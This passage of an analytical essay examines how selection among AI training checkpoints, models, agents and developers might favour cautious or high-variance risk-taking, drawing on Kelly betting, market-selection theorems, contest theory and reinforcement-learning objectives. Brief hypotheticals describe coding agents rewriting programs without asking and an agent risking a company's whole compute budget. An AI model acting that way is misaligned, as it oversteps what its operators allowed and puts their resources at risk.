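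Very little separation is needed to reverse the result in Dai's game. Suppose the gamblers form two equal groups with separate luck, and pool and divide their numbers again after each period. Their long-run growth factor rises from about 32 to about 126, which beats the cautious type's 100. Without this pooling, each group still grows by a factor of only about 32 in a typical history, so both fall behind unless they keep splitting into more groups.

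Hanson replied that everyone already agreed about independent risks, and that the dispute concerned the correlated part. This is fair as a defense of the theorem, but it leaves open how much of the risk remains correlated as a lineage grows. Running AI copies for different customers separates them from one another's accidents, but a flaw in their common weights can still affect them all.

Dai also gave an example to support the objection that selection shapes strategies, not utility functions. If the gamblers' luck were shared in odd-numbered periods and independent in even-numbered ones, a successful creature would need logarithmic preferences in odd periods and linear ones in even periods. Dai thought this stretched the idea of a utility function too far. Investors, by comparison, have one set of preferences about their total income, which determines their attitude to each investment.

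Hanson's description can be defended in the same way. A creature with logarithmic preferences about its whole lineage's growth does not need to change them from period to period. Under Robson's rule, they make it risk-neutral in even periods and cautious in odd ones. But it needs to know how much its relatives share its luck, and without that knowledge it could evolve only rules of thumb.

### Samuelson's objection to Kelly betting

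The economist Paul Samuelson raised a different objection, to the idea that everyone ought to follow the Kelly rule. He accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who keeps betting differently, if the game lasts long enough. That doesn't mean everyone should bet this way, because people may reasonably care about how much they win or lose in the unlikely cases.

For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the Kelly rule stakes 20% of the bettor's wealth. After 20 bets with the expected 12 wins, the bettor has about 1.5 times the starting amount. Someone who stakes everything each time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of avoiding ruin, but would then have more than a million times the starting amount. The average result of staking everything is 38 times the starting amount, compared with 2.2 times for Kelly. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired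 Convective-Diffusion Equation* finds the same pattern in a continuous approximation, where betting everything maximizes the mean through rare and extremely lucrative outcomes, though few people would bet that way.

Bettors with other degrees of risk aversion fall between these extremes. A bettor who values wealth by its square root should stake about 38% each time, and one who values it by −1/wealth, which makes losses weigh more heavily than the logarithm does, should stake about 10%. Neither stake moves toward the Kelly rule's 20% as the number of remaining bets grows, so a long horizon gives these bettors no reason to adopt that rule. Dai found the same gap in Hanson's argument.

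*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends the logarithm on other grounds. The paradox concerns a game whose expected winnings are infinite but which few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by supposing that people value money logarithmically. The paper argues that Bernoulli had unknowingly replaced an average over many parallel players with one player's growth rate over time. It also objects that a freely chosen utility function can justify reckless behavior.

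The growth rate over time predicts who will be rich after many bets, but it cannot show that the square-root bettor is making a mistake, since that bettor knowingly accepts a worse typical result for a better chance of a very large one. Whether the bettor's preferences are reasonable hardly matters for selection, though. In a typical history, a lineage of square-root bettors would grow by only about 0.1% per bet, compared with 2% for Kelly bettors, and would shrink relative to them.

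### Do markets select logarithmic investors?

Economists have asked a similar question about investors. The market selection hypothesis holds that markets shift wealth toward rational traders. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the theorems on this hypothesis. These theorems at first seem to conflict on whether attitudes to risk matter.

In 1992 Blume and Easley modeled traders who follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. Each asset pays out in just one state of the world. If all the traders save the same fraction of their wealth, a trader who has correct beliefs and maximizes the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually owns everything.

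Suppose it rains in 60% of periods. A logarithmic investor who knows this puts 60% of savings into the asset that pays when it rains and 40% into the one that pays when it is dry. A rival divides its savings 80 to 20. Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio between their wealth. Rain multiplies that ratio by 60/80, and dry weather multiplies it by 40/20. On average its logarithm rises by

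0.6 × ln(0.75) + 0.4 × ln(2) ≈ 0.105

per period, so the logarithmic investor gains on the rival by about 11% per period. Saving can outweigh this advantage. If the logarithmic investor saves 80% of its wealth each period and the rival saves 90%, the rival slowly takes over.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose how much to consume and save. They assumed complete markets, in which traders can insure against every possible outcome. Survival then depends on the accuracy of traders' beliefs and on their patience, not on their attitudes to risk.

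The reason is that in complete markets traders keep trading until no exchange could benefit both sides. For traders A and B this means that the ratio

[β_Aᵗ × P_A × u_A′(c_A)] / [β_Bᵗ × P_B × u_B′(c_B)]

stays constant over time. Here β is a trader's patience, t is the number of periods so far, P is the probability that the trader had assigned to the events so far, and u′(c) is the value to the trader of a little more consumption. If A and B are equally patient and hold the same correct beliefs, the first two terms cancel, so u_A′(c_A) stays in a fixed proportion to u_B′(c_B). Suppose A's consumption shrank toward zero. The value to A of a little more would rise without limit, so B's would have to rise too, which means that B's consumption would also shrink toward zero. That is impossible while the economy still has goods to consume. Both traders therefore survive, even if one is much more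 cautious than the other.

This does not mean that markets tolerate every attitude to gambling, because the theorem compares more cautious traders with less cautious ones and does not cover those who are risk-neutral or enjoy risk. The assumptions of this kind of model include that every trader is risk-averse to some degree and that total resources stay within fixed bounds (Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*).

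| Result | Saving | Insurance | What decides long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinn | None: growth follows directly from each gamble | None | Expected logarithm of growth |
| Blume and Easley's 1992 model | Fixed rules, the same for all | Against every outcome | Expected logarithm of growth |
| Sandroni; Blume and Easley, complete markets | Chosen by each trader | Against every outcome | Beliefs and patience |
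| Blume and Easley, incomplete markets | Chosen by each trader | Against some outcomes only | Attitudes to risk can matter too |

When markets are incomplete, even accurate traders can lose their share of the wealth by saving too little. Blume and Easley describe a case in which over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, and accurate traders respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is optimal given their preferences. The Kelly rule seems more robust. *Dreamtime Finance*, another post by Hanson, quotes research in which a version of the rule resists invasion by other strategies in both complete and incomplete markets.

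AI copies seem closer to Sinn's model than to complete markets. A model cannot buy an asset that pays out in running copies if the developer withdraws the model, and its copies do not choose how much of their earnings to reinvest. Developers, by contrast, can save, insure against some losses and raise money from investors. Even so, selection among firms need not favor those that maximize profits. Blume and Easley report a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually. Such firms pay out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses exhausts it. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

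## When would selection favor high-variance gambling?

In the calculations so far, selection favors caution when copies share their luck. These calculations assume that each round's luck is independent of earlier rounds, that resources turn into copies at a constant rate, and that a type can grow without having to beat competitors. Selection can favor high-variance gambling when one of these assumptions fails, or temporarily while the gamblers are rare.

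### Contests with one winner

Suppose five AI developers are about to release models that would all score 100 on the test customers trust most. The highest score wins the whole market, and customers choose at random among tied models, so each developer has a 0.20 chance of winning. One developer then switches to an untried training method, and its score now follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 20. The switch lowers the developer's expected score but doubles its chance of winning to about 0.40, because the model only has to land more than a quarter of a standard deviation above its mean to beat 100.

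Gambling is the better strategy here because the size of a defeat doesn't matter. Losing with a score of 60 is no worse for the developer than losing with a score of 99. Even the threat of withdrawal might not deter gambling, because playing safe would become equally good only if the chance of losing the market after winning it reached about one half.

The other four developers can respond. The table gives one developer's chance of winning, depending on how many rivals already gamble and whether the gamblers' scores are independent or identical.

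| Rivals gambling | Independent: play safe | Independent: gamble | Identical: play safe | Identical: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With independent luck, gambling is the better choice whatever the others do. But if all five gamble, each again has a 0.20 chance of being selected, so none of them gains. Their average score falls to 95, although the best of the five averages about 118. If each gamble also carried an independent 5% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 23%.

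If the gamblers all use the same method and get the same score, gambling stops being an advantage once two developers have adopted it. A lone cautious developer facing four such gamblers would win 60% of the time. Shared luck therefore limits gambling in this contest too, though for a different reason than in the growth calculations.

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) studies contests in which a fixed proportion of the contestants win. It finds that contestants should choose a riskier performance, less correlated with the others, when fewer than half win, and a safer, more correlated one when more than half win. For example, suppose the untried method had a mean of 100, the same as the usual method. Against four rivals who all score 100, the gambler would finish first half the time and last half the time. Gambling would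 therefore raise its chance of winning from one in five to one in two if only the top contestant won, but lower it from four in five to one in two if all but the bottom contestant won. If customers dropped only the worst of the five models, the original gamble would cut the developer's chance of surviving from 0.80 to 0.40.

Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, concluded that contestants should maximize variability from a weak position and minimize it from a strong one. If a developer's rivals score 100, a model that would score 90 is certain to lose. A gamble that lowers its average score by five points but has a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 23% chance of winning. A model that would score 105 is certain to win without the gamble, and taking it would reduce that chance to 50%.

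### Does winning contests breed gamblers?

Economists had long conjectured that winner-take-all games such as patent races would lead to the survival of risk-takers. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) tested this in a model and found it only partly right. In each round, a very large population is randomly divided into groups of equal size, and every member takes the gamble that its type always takes. The member with the highest outcome in each group then has enough offspring of its own type to replace the whole group, and the others have none.

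When the groups are pairs, selection favors whichever type comes out ahead more often, regardless of the margin, so the safe type can win. One of Dekel and Scotchmer's gambles yields 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so its mean is 1. It loses two thirds of its contests against the safe type, which always gets 1, and the safe type takes over. Another gamble with the same mean yields 1.5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, and it drives out the safe type.

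In groups of five, the first gamble wins as well. A single gambler among four safe players wins a third of the time, more than its one-fifth share of the group, and gamblers keep an advantage at every other mixture of the two types. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, selection favors what they call tail dominance, which means having a better chance than the alternative of reaching very high outcomes, however badly the gamble does otherwise. A gamble with only a 1% chance of beating the safe outcome would spread even if it started out rare, in groups of more than 100.

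The result is weaker if the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose one type gets 1 or 2 with equal chances and the other gets 0 or 2. In a large population somebody almost always gets 2, so the first type's advantage of getting 1 instead of 0 almost never matters, and the population alternates between the two types. A gambling type does prevail in a large population with rare mutations if it can reach outcomes that the other type cannot.

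Applying this to AI is an inference, and the answer depends on who competes with whom. If each customer tries two agents and keeps the better one, selection should favor agents that usually do slightly better, but if each customer tries dozens, it should favor agents that occasionally produce brilliant results. The race to build the most capable model looks more like a single contest, which would favor developers willing to attempt results that no safe method can achieve.

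*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, argues that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest, because the first developer to reach key capabilities captures a disproportionate share of the rewards. That may become true, but several developers currently sell frontier models, so a developer can come second and stay in business. Individual contracts may be closer to winner-take-all, and buyers may have reason to offer them that way. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) found in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that giving the whole prize to the top performer maximizes expected effort under a wide range of conditions, even when contestants also choose how much risk to take.

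### Gamblers with a small share

A gamble costs a rare type less than a common one, at least in the short run. In Frank's approximation, a type's share tends to rise in the next round if

μ − qρσ²

is higher for that type than for its rival. Here q is the type's share of the population, and μ, ρ and σ² are its average success, correlation and variance, as before. The formula assumes small swings and no correlation between the two types. At equal ρ and σ², the penalty is nine times as large for a model with 90% of all running copies as for a model with 10%.

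A gamble can raise a rare type's average share but lower a common type's, because a common type largely competes with itself. Suppose a model's numbers either double or halve, with equal chances, while its rival's stay the same. If the model starts with 10% of all copies, its share rises to 18.2% or falls to 5.3%, for an average of 11.7%. If it starts with 90%, its share rises to 94.7% or falls to 81.8%, for an average of 88.3%. In both cases the gamble has a geometric mean of 1, so it brings no long-run growth.

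This effect does not overturn the long-run result, because the ratio of risky to safe copies changes by the same factor whatever the starting share. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, write one investor's share after T periods as

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − λ)/λ) × e^(T × R))

where λ is the investor's starting share and R is how much faster the rival has grown per period, measured in logarithms. As T increases, R approaches the difference between the two expected logarithms of growth. The exponential term then grows without limit or shrinks to zero, and λ, which does not change, no longer matters.

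The coding agents from earlier show both effects. With shared luck, the risky agents each leave 3 copies or each leave 0.5, while the safe ones each leave 1.4. If the risky type starts with 10% of all copies, its average share over all possible histories is nearly 15% after eight rounds. But in a typical history, with four wins and four losses, its share falls below 4%, and its share grows in only 36% of histories. After 25 wins and 25 losses, its share is about 0.01%. The average rises at first because a share that starts at 10% can lose at most ten points but can gain many more.

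This temporary advantage may matter for AI, since eight rounds of releases could take about four years. In that time, a new developer might gain a large share from one lucky gamble and then become more careful, because the same swings would harm it more. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers behave this way.

Whether a small competitor benefits from extra risk depends on how much risk its larger rival takes. Lo and colleagues modeled two investors who each divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one that either doubles or halves. The Kelly rule puts half in the risky asset. If the larger investor follows that rule, the smaller one should too, because both hold the same risky asset and extra risk would reduce the smaller one's expected share of wealth. If the larger investor puts in only 20%, a rival with a tenth of the wealth would maximize its expected share after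 one period by putting in everything. By analogy, a small AI developer would gain more from taking risks that its large rival avoids than from taking more of the risks that both already take.

The advantage of being rare can preserve gamblers indefinitely in a setting Frank considers, where there are many separate places, each with independent luck and its own limited resources. The swings average out across places, so the population settles where the two types do equally well. If a risky type's average success is 0.02 higher than a safe type's and its ρσ² is 0.1 within each place, gamblers settle at q = 0.02/0.1, or 20% of the population. For AI, the places might be industries or countries with separate customers. A flaw that struck one model everywhere at once would break the assumption that luck is independent across places.

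### Luck that descendants inherit

A risk is heritable when the outcome is drawn once for a variant and then passed on to its descendants. Heller and Robson (2021) showed in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving* that heritable risk can make selection favor gambles that look bad on average.

Suppose a developer creates 100 variants of a model with an untested training method. Ten of them turn out well and multiply by 1.5 in every round, while the other 90 multiply by 0.9. A rival creates 100 variants with an established method, and each multiplies by 1.2. After one round the gambling developer has 96 copies and the rival has 120. The gamblers' average growth factor is only 0.96, so they would die out if every copy drew its luck afresh in each round. But the successful variants make up more and more of the population:

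| Round | Copies from good variants | Copies from poor variants | All gamblers | Safe copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 | 96 | 120 |
| 5 | 76 | 53 | 129 | 249 |
| 10 | 577 | 31 | 608 | 619 |
| 11 | 865 | 28 | 893 | 743 |
| 20 | 33,253 | 11 | 33,264 | 3,834 |

The gamblers take the lead in round 11. Correlation between parents and offspring thus helps a type grow, while correlation within a generation hinders its growth.

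In Heller and Robson's model, lineages do not keep their luck forever. Growth is continuous, and each individual redraws its inherited birth rate at some rate λ. If the possible birth rates x_k have probabilities q_k, the population's long-run birth rate x* solves

x* = λ × Σ q_k x_k / (λ + x* − x_k)

The equation balances the faster reproduction of individuals with high birth rates against redraws, which give some of them new random rates. The resulting growth rate is always above the average birth rate and within λ of the highest possible birth rate. Heller and Robson's example is a 10% chance of a 5% annual birth rate and a 90% chance of zero, which averages 0.5% a year. If individuals redraw at a rate of 1% a year, the population grows by about 4.1% a year, because 82% of its members have the high birth rate at any time.

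The highest possible outcome therefore matters a great deal even if it is unlikely, which can lead selection to favor a taste for rare large gains. Diminishing returns work against this taste, since twice the resources usually bring less than twice the offspring. For example, let the growth rate in percent be the square root of resources, and let λ be 5%. Four units for certain give 2% growth. An even chance of eight units or nothing gives about 1.8%, so selection favors refusing it. A 1% chance of 400 units also averages four units but gives about 15% growth, so selection favors taking it. Heller and Robson think this combination may help explain why generally cautious people also buy lottery tickets.

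Their result holds only if there are many separate families. Suppose a thousand families start with one member each, and in each period every family either quadruples or dies out, with equal chances. The total population doubles each period on average, but after ten periods only about one family is left, with about a million members. That family then has an even chance of dying out in the next period. Once a single family makes up most of the population, its inherited luck becomes a risk that most of the population shares.

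Heller and Robson simulated this with 3,000 individuals in 300 families, in which a change of luck affected a whole family at once. Theory for a very large population predicted growth of 0.014% a year. When individuals rarely moved between families, most of the population ended up in a few families, and the whole population eventually died out. When individuals moved at least a quarter as often as families redrew their luck, growth was close to the prediction, because members of successful families had spread to many others.

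Training methods seem to fit this kind of gamble well. Developers lose little by discarding failed variants, and a successful variant's copies and fine-tuned descendants inherit its strengths. Selection among developers might therefore favor those that try many unusual designs. An agent that gambles anew on every task does not get this benefit, because its descendants do not inherit its luck. But there are few large AI lineages, so a successful method may soon expose most running copies to the same hidden flaw. The AI counterpart of moving between families might be rivals adopting the method in their own models, but this would also spread any flaw in the method itself.

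### Accelerating returns

Returns accelerate when each additional unit of resources is worth more than the last, which often happens below a threshold. A bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night will die if it finds only nine, so a hungry bird may do best by gambling, even if it finds fewer seeds on average.

*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) used simulations to test whether selection for steadiness across generations would cancel this advantage. Populations of up to 5,000 individuals evolved for 2,000 seasons, with 100 runs of each setting. Each individual inherited a tendency to gamble or play safe, which occasionally mutated.

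Haaland and colleagues' first model had no acceleration. The safe option always paid 1.8, and the gamble paid 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chances, for an average of 2. They varied how often individuals chose before reproducing and how correlated their luck was. When luck was independent or only weakly correlated, the gamble took over, even when individuals chose only once and nearly half of them had almost no offspring. When luck was strongly correlated and individuals chose only once or twice, the safe option won. For a single choice, Robson's rule gives a switching point at a correlation of about 0.23. With ten choices per lifetime, nearly everyone gambled at every level of correlation, because good and bad results averaged out before reproduction.

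The second model added an S-shaped relation between energy and offspring, which accelerates at low energy and flattens at high energy. Individuals with low energy could take a gamble that would raise or lower their energy by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At an energy of 0.2, the gamble raises expected offspring by about 6%. Selection favored caution only if individuals made one or two choices and both their energy levels and their gambling luck were highly correlated. Haaland and colleagues explain that even if all the gamblers lose together, some start with enough energy to do well. The two models differ in more than the shape of returns, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of accelerating returns.

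Random variation among individuals can help a type that is far from what its environment rewards. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) found in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that selection almost always reduces such variation, except where success rises steeply and at an accelerating rate. In that case, the gains of a few offspring that land closer to the best value outweigh the losses of those that land farther away.

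Funding could create the same kind of threshold for an AI company. Suppose a startup needs $100 million to train its next model and will close without it. A dependable product would earn $60 million. A risky one has a 30% chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing. The risky product earns half as much on average, but it is the startup's only chance of surviving. A company already sure of $120 million would not need to gamble to survive. If investors renew funding only for startups that pass such thresholds, most of the poorly funded startups that survive will be ones that gambled and won.

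Limited liability has a similar effect, because a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a company worth $10 million can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $20 million or causing $40 million of damage. On average, the gamble destroys $10 million. But the owners end up with either $30 million or nothing, an average of $15 million, and other people bear the remaining $30 million of damage if the gamble fails.

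Whether selection then favors such companies depends again on whether they fail independently or together. An investor who backs 100 of them with independent gambles can expect their total value to grow by half each round. But if all 100 build on one base model and its failure would bankrupt them all, the first failure leaves the investor nothing to reinvest. This argument is based on incentives rather than data on how AI companies behave, and a company's reputation or its insurer may restrain it long before the law does.

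### Evidence from simulated AI races

Recent experiments offer some evidence about how people behave under competition, though they use games instead of real companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game designed by Domingos and Han. In each round, each company develops either safely, advancing by 1, or unsafely, advancing by 1.5. Safe development has a cost, and unsafe development gives a higher immediate payoff whatever the other company does. After a hidden number of rounds, the leading company wins a prize of 100. The winner faces a possible setback only after winning, and the setback is more likely the more often the winner chose unsafe development.

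Under these rules, a company that is behind has little reason for restraint, since it faces the setback only if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested such a race in a behavioral experiment and found that falling behind led participants to develop less safely. This matches the advice of Tsetlin and colleagues for contestants in a weak position. It also fits earlier contest experiments, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that frontier language models play the race with more extreme policies than people do.

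The experiments measure how players respond to incentives within a race, not which developers attract the most compute and users over many rounds, so they support only part of the argument about selection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such models and experiments apply to real development only under certain conditions. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can make competition safer.

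Theoretical work suggests that the size of the risk also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In the model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high enough, although slowing down together is harder when each can hide its capabilities.

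Selection can favor reckless developers when the accidents they cause also destroy careful ones. Suppose the two types start out equal in size, reckless developers grow by a factor of 1.5 per round and careful ones by 1.4, and recklessness creates a 5% chance in each round of an accident that ends AI development for everyone. The accident destroys both types equally, so it does not change the ratio between them. After 20 rounds there is a 36% chance that any developers remain, but if they do, the reckless ones are about four times as large. If regulators could instead shut down only the reckless developers after an accident, the same 5% risk would eventually eliminate them and leave the careful ones in business.

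## What gets selected in AI development, and by whom?

Much of the selection in AI development happens while a model is still in training, which is faster than the years it takes for careful and reckless developers to compete. Ordinary training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward on average, so it favors roughly risk-neutral behavior with respect to reward. People then decide which trained models to release, copy and withdraw, and one decision can affect every copy of a model. Selection after training can therefore favor different attitudes to risk than selection during training.

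### From single attempts to whole companies

Selection can act on anything from a single habit of a model to the company that built it. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | What carries over | Who or what decides | Pace | Do copies share the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior in training | A tendency to act in a certain way | A program or model that assigns rewards | Minutes to hours | Mostly not, since each attempt earns its own reward |
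| Checkpoint | All the weights at one moment | The developer, using test results | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Released model | The weights | The developer, customers and governments | Months | Yes, if the developer withdraws the model |
| Derived model | Most of what the base model learned | Whoever fine-tunes or merges models | Days to months | Partly, through flaws in the base model |
| Deployed agent | Weights, instructions and tools | Customers and operators | Hours to months | Partly, through flaws that all the agents have |
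| Developer | Staff, methods and models | Investors, customers, courts and governments | Years | Yes, for all the developer's models |

During training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and each update to the weights makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. The developer periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint. When the developer chooses between checkpoints, it keeps or discards all of a checkpoint's habits together, so a bad habit can survive because it happens to come with good test scores. Biologists call this effect hitchhiking when it occurs in genes.

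Training offers far more rounds of selection than the market does. A single training run in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) had 50 updates with 512 attempts each and cost about $500. A model lineage with two releases a year would take 25 years to reach 50.

The levels can also work against each other. Suppose the coding agents from the earlier example earn more reward on average when they rewrite large parts of a program without asking. Training would then strengthen the habit, but if one especially bad rewrite later led the developer to withdraw the model, the habit would disappear along with every copy.

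### Why average reward makes training risk-neutral

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its standard objective for language models, which is to maximize

E[r(x, y)]

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r is the reward. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, call this objective risk-neutral. In practice, the model produces several responses to each prompt. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

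Suppose an agent can do a task by a safe method that always earns 0.6, or by a gamble that has a 40% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. It makes 1,000 attempts, half of them safe, and the average reward is 0.5. Each safe attempt has an advantage of 0.1, for a total of +50. Among the gambles, 200 win and have an advantage of +0.5, while 300 lose and have an advantage of −0.5, for a total of −50. The update therefore makes the safe method more likely.

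If the gamble won 65% of the time, the totals would be −12.5 for the safe method and +12.5 for the gamble. Training would then favor gambling, even though 35% of the gambles earned nothing.

Shared luck matters less here than it does in a population of organisms. Even if all the gambles in one update win or lose together, the update shifts the log odds that the model will gamble by a small amount, proportional to the difference in reward. Over many small updates these shifts average arithmetically, as shared swings do in a population that grows continuously. The main exception is a run of early losses that makes gambling so rare that the model hardly ever tries it again.

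Some algorithms are not quite risk-neutral. GRPO, a popular one, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, a step that Jiang and colleagues leave out because it introduces bias. If the agent has only these two methods, and all its gambles on a prompt win or lose together, the division removes the effect of how large the wins and losses are, so only their frequency matters. A gamble with a 55% chance of earning 1 would then beat the sure 0.6, even though its average reward is lower.

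### When only the best attempt counts

Developers can instead reward a group of attempts based on the best one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the practical reason that users often prompt a model several times and look for one response that works. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

This changes which method is better in the example. The best of four safe attempts still earns 0.6. The best of four gambles earns 1 unless all four fail, so its expected reward is

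1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

The gamble is better even with two attempts, with an expected reward of 0.64. With four attempts, it is best to gamble about 84% of the time, because an occasional safe attempt protects against all four failing. This raises the expected reward slightly, to 0.88.

Gambling loses its advantage if all four gambles win or lose together, because the best of them then earns only 0.4 on average. If they share one draw with probability c and draw separately otherwise, the four gambles beat the sure 0.6 only when c is below about 0.57. Shared outcomes are realistic here, because a method that cannot solve a certain problem will fail however often the model tries it.

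Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained models to maximize the best reward among k attempts. They first used a toy problem in which each attempt is a number. The reward is the number squared, or zero if the number is above 1. The attempts vary around a target with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can move the target. With one attempt, the best target is about 0.86, which puts about 8% of attempts over the limit. With more attempts, the best target moves closer to the limit, because one number just below 1 makes up for several failures. Walder and Karkhanis call this "more risk tolerant".

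They found a similar trade-off in language models that solved mathematics problems:

| Model | Training rewarded | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Single attempts | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Best of eight | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single attempts | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best of eight | 48.6% | 61.9% |

The trade-off is not inevitable, since changing k gradually during training improved both results.

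Jiang and colleagues use a formula in which one number, β, sets the attitude to risk:

(1/β) × ln E[e^(βr)]

When β is close to zero, the formula gives the average reward. As β rises, the result approaches the highest possible reward, and as β falls below zero, it approaches the lowest. At a β of 4, the gamble with a 40% chance of earning 1 is worth as much as a sure 0.78, but at −4 it is worth only 0.12. The gamble is worth more than the sure 0.6 once β exceeds about 1.67.

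Training with a positive β improved pass@k on six sets of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy on single attempts. This improvement may have little to do with a willingness to accept losses. In a simpler experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave a program 100 possible actions with fixed rewards and started it near an action worth 0.6. With ordinary training, the program stayed there, but with a β of 4 or more it found the best action, worth 1. None of these actions was a gamble, so the experiment shows that the formula encourages exploration (trying unfamiliar actions).

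Rewarding the best result makes the most sense when people need only one solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model on a single scientific or engineering problem to look for a record-breaking solution. They warn that training on average reward can make a model settle for safe actions, and use exponential weights like those in the formula above. In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, their method produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

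Interest in such objectives has continued. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) also measures success by the highest reward, and *CURIO* (2026) uses exponential weights and a curiosity bonus. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a growing focus on pass@k in training for reasoning. Some training is risk-averse instead. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for improving a model's worst responses, and *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective extended what models could solve.

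Training a model for its best attempt spreads a habit of gambling only if somebody reuses the model's weights. In a search for one record-breaking program, people keep the program and no longer need the model that found it. The habit is more likely to spread when developers use best-of-k rewards to train models for general release.

### Reward is not the same as resources

A model that is risk-neutral about reward can have almost any attitude to risk in money or compute, because reward need not be proportional to either. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a project within budget and 0 otherwise. One plan costs $90 for certain, and another is equally likely to cost $50 or $120. With a budget of $100, the first plan always earns the reward and the second earns it half the time, so training teaches the agent to play safe, even though the safe plan costs $5 more on average. With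 a budget of $60, only the second plan can earn the reward, so training teaches the agent to gamble.

A model may also carry its habits into situations that training did not test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a blog post about predicting what motivates AIs, points out that models that act the same in training can behave very differently in deployment, depending on their motivations. For example, two coding agents might both take risks in training, one because it seeks high test scores and the other because it imitates bold programmers. If each were given control of a company's computing budget, the first might have no interest in gambling with it, while the second might risk all of it on an ambitious project.

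Some of an assistant's attitudes may come from its training text rather than from reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. If so, an assistant's attitude to gambling with money could come partly from the people and fictional characters in that text.

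Reward and resources could become more closely linked if models keep learning after release. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the post that the clarification follows up, raises this possibility and asks how it would affect predictions. An agent that learned from its own profits and losses would have a reward tied directly to money. Its attitude to risk would still depend on how that reward was calculated. Training on the average logarithm of profits would make it more cautious than training on average profits.

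### When AIs design their successors

AI systems increasingly help to design new ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which programs design their own successors while people decide how much compute to give them. Each program m produces successor n with a fixed probability Q_nm. Its fitness, f_m, is the compute that people allot to its successors. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

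y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

Designs never return to an earlier program, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. This is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the arithmetic mean fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. For example, a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 3 and 0.5 has an exponent of about 1.22.

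This looks like Robson's rule, but the geometric average in Robson's rule is taken over random events that affect a whole type at once. Harris's model has no such events. Each program's fitness is fixed, and changes in the population are completely predictable. Chance affects only which successor a program designs, and the equation averages over the possible successors within each generation.

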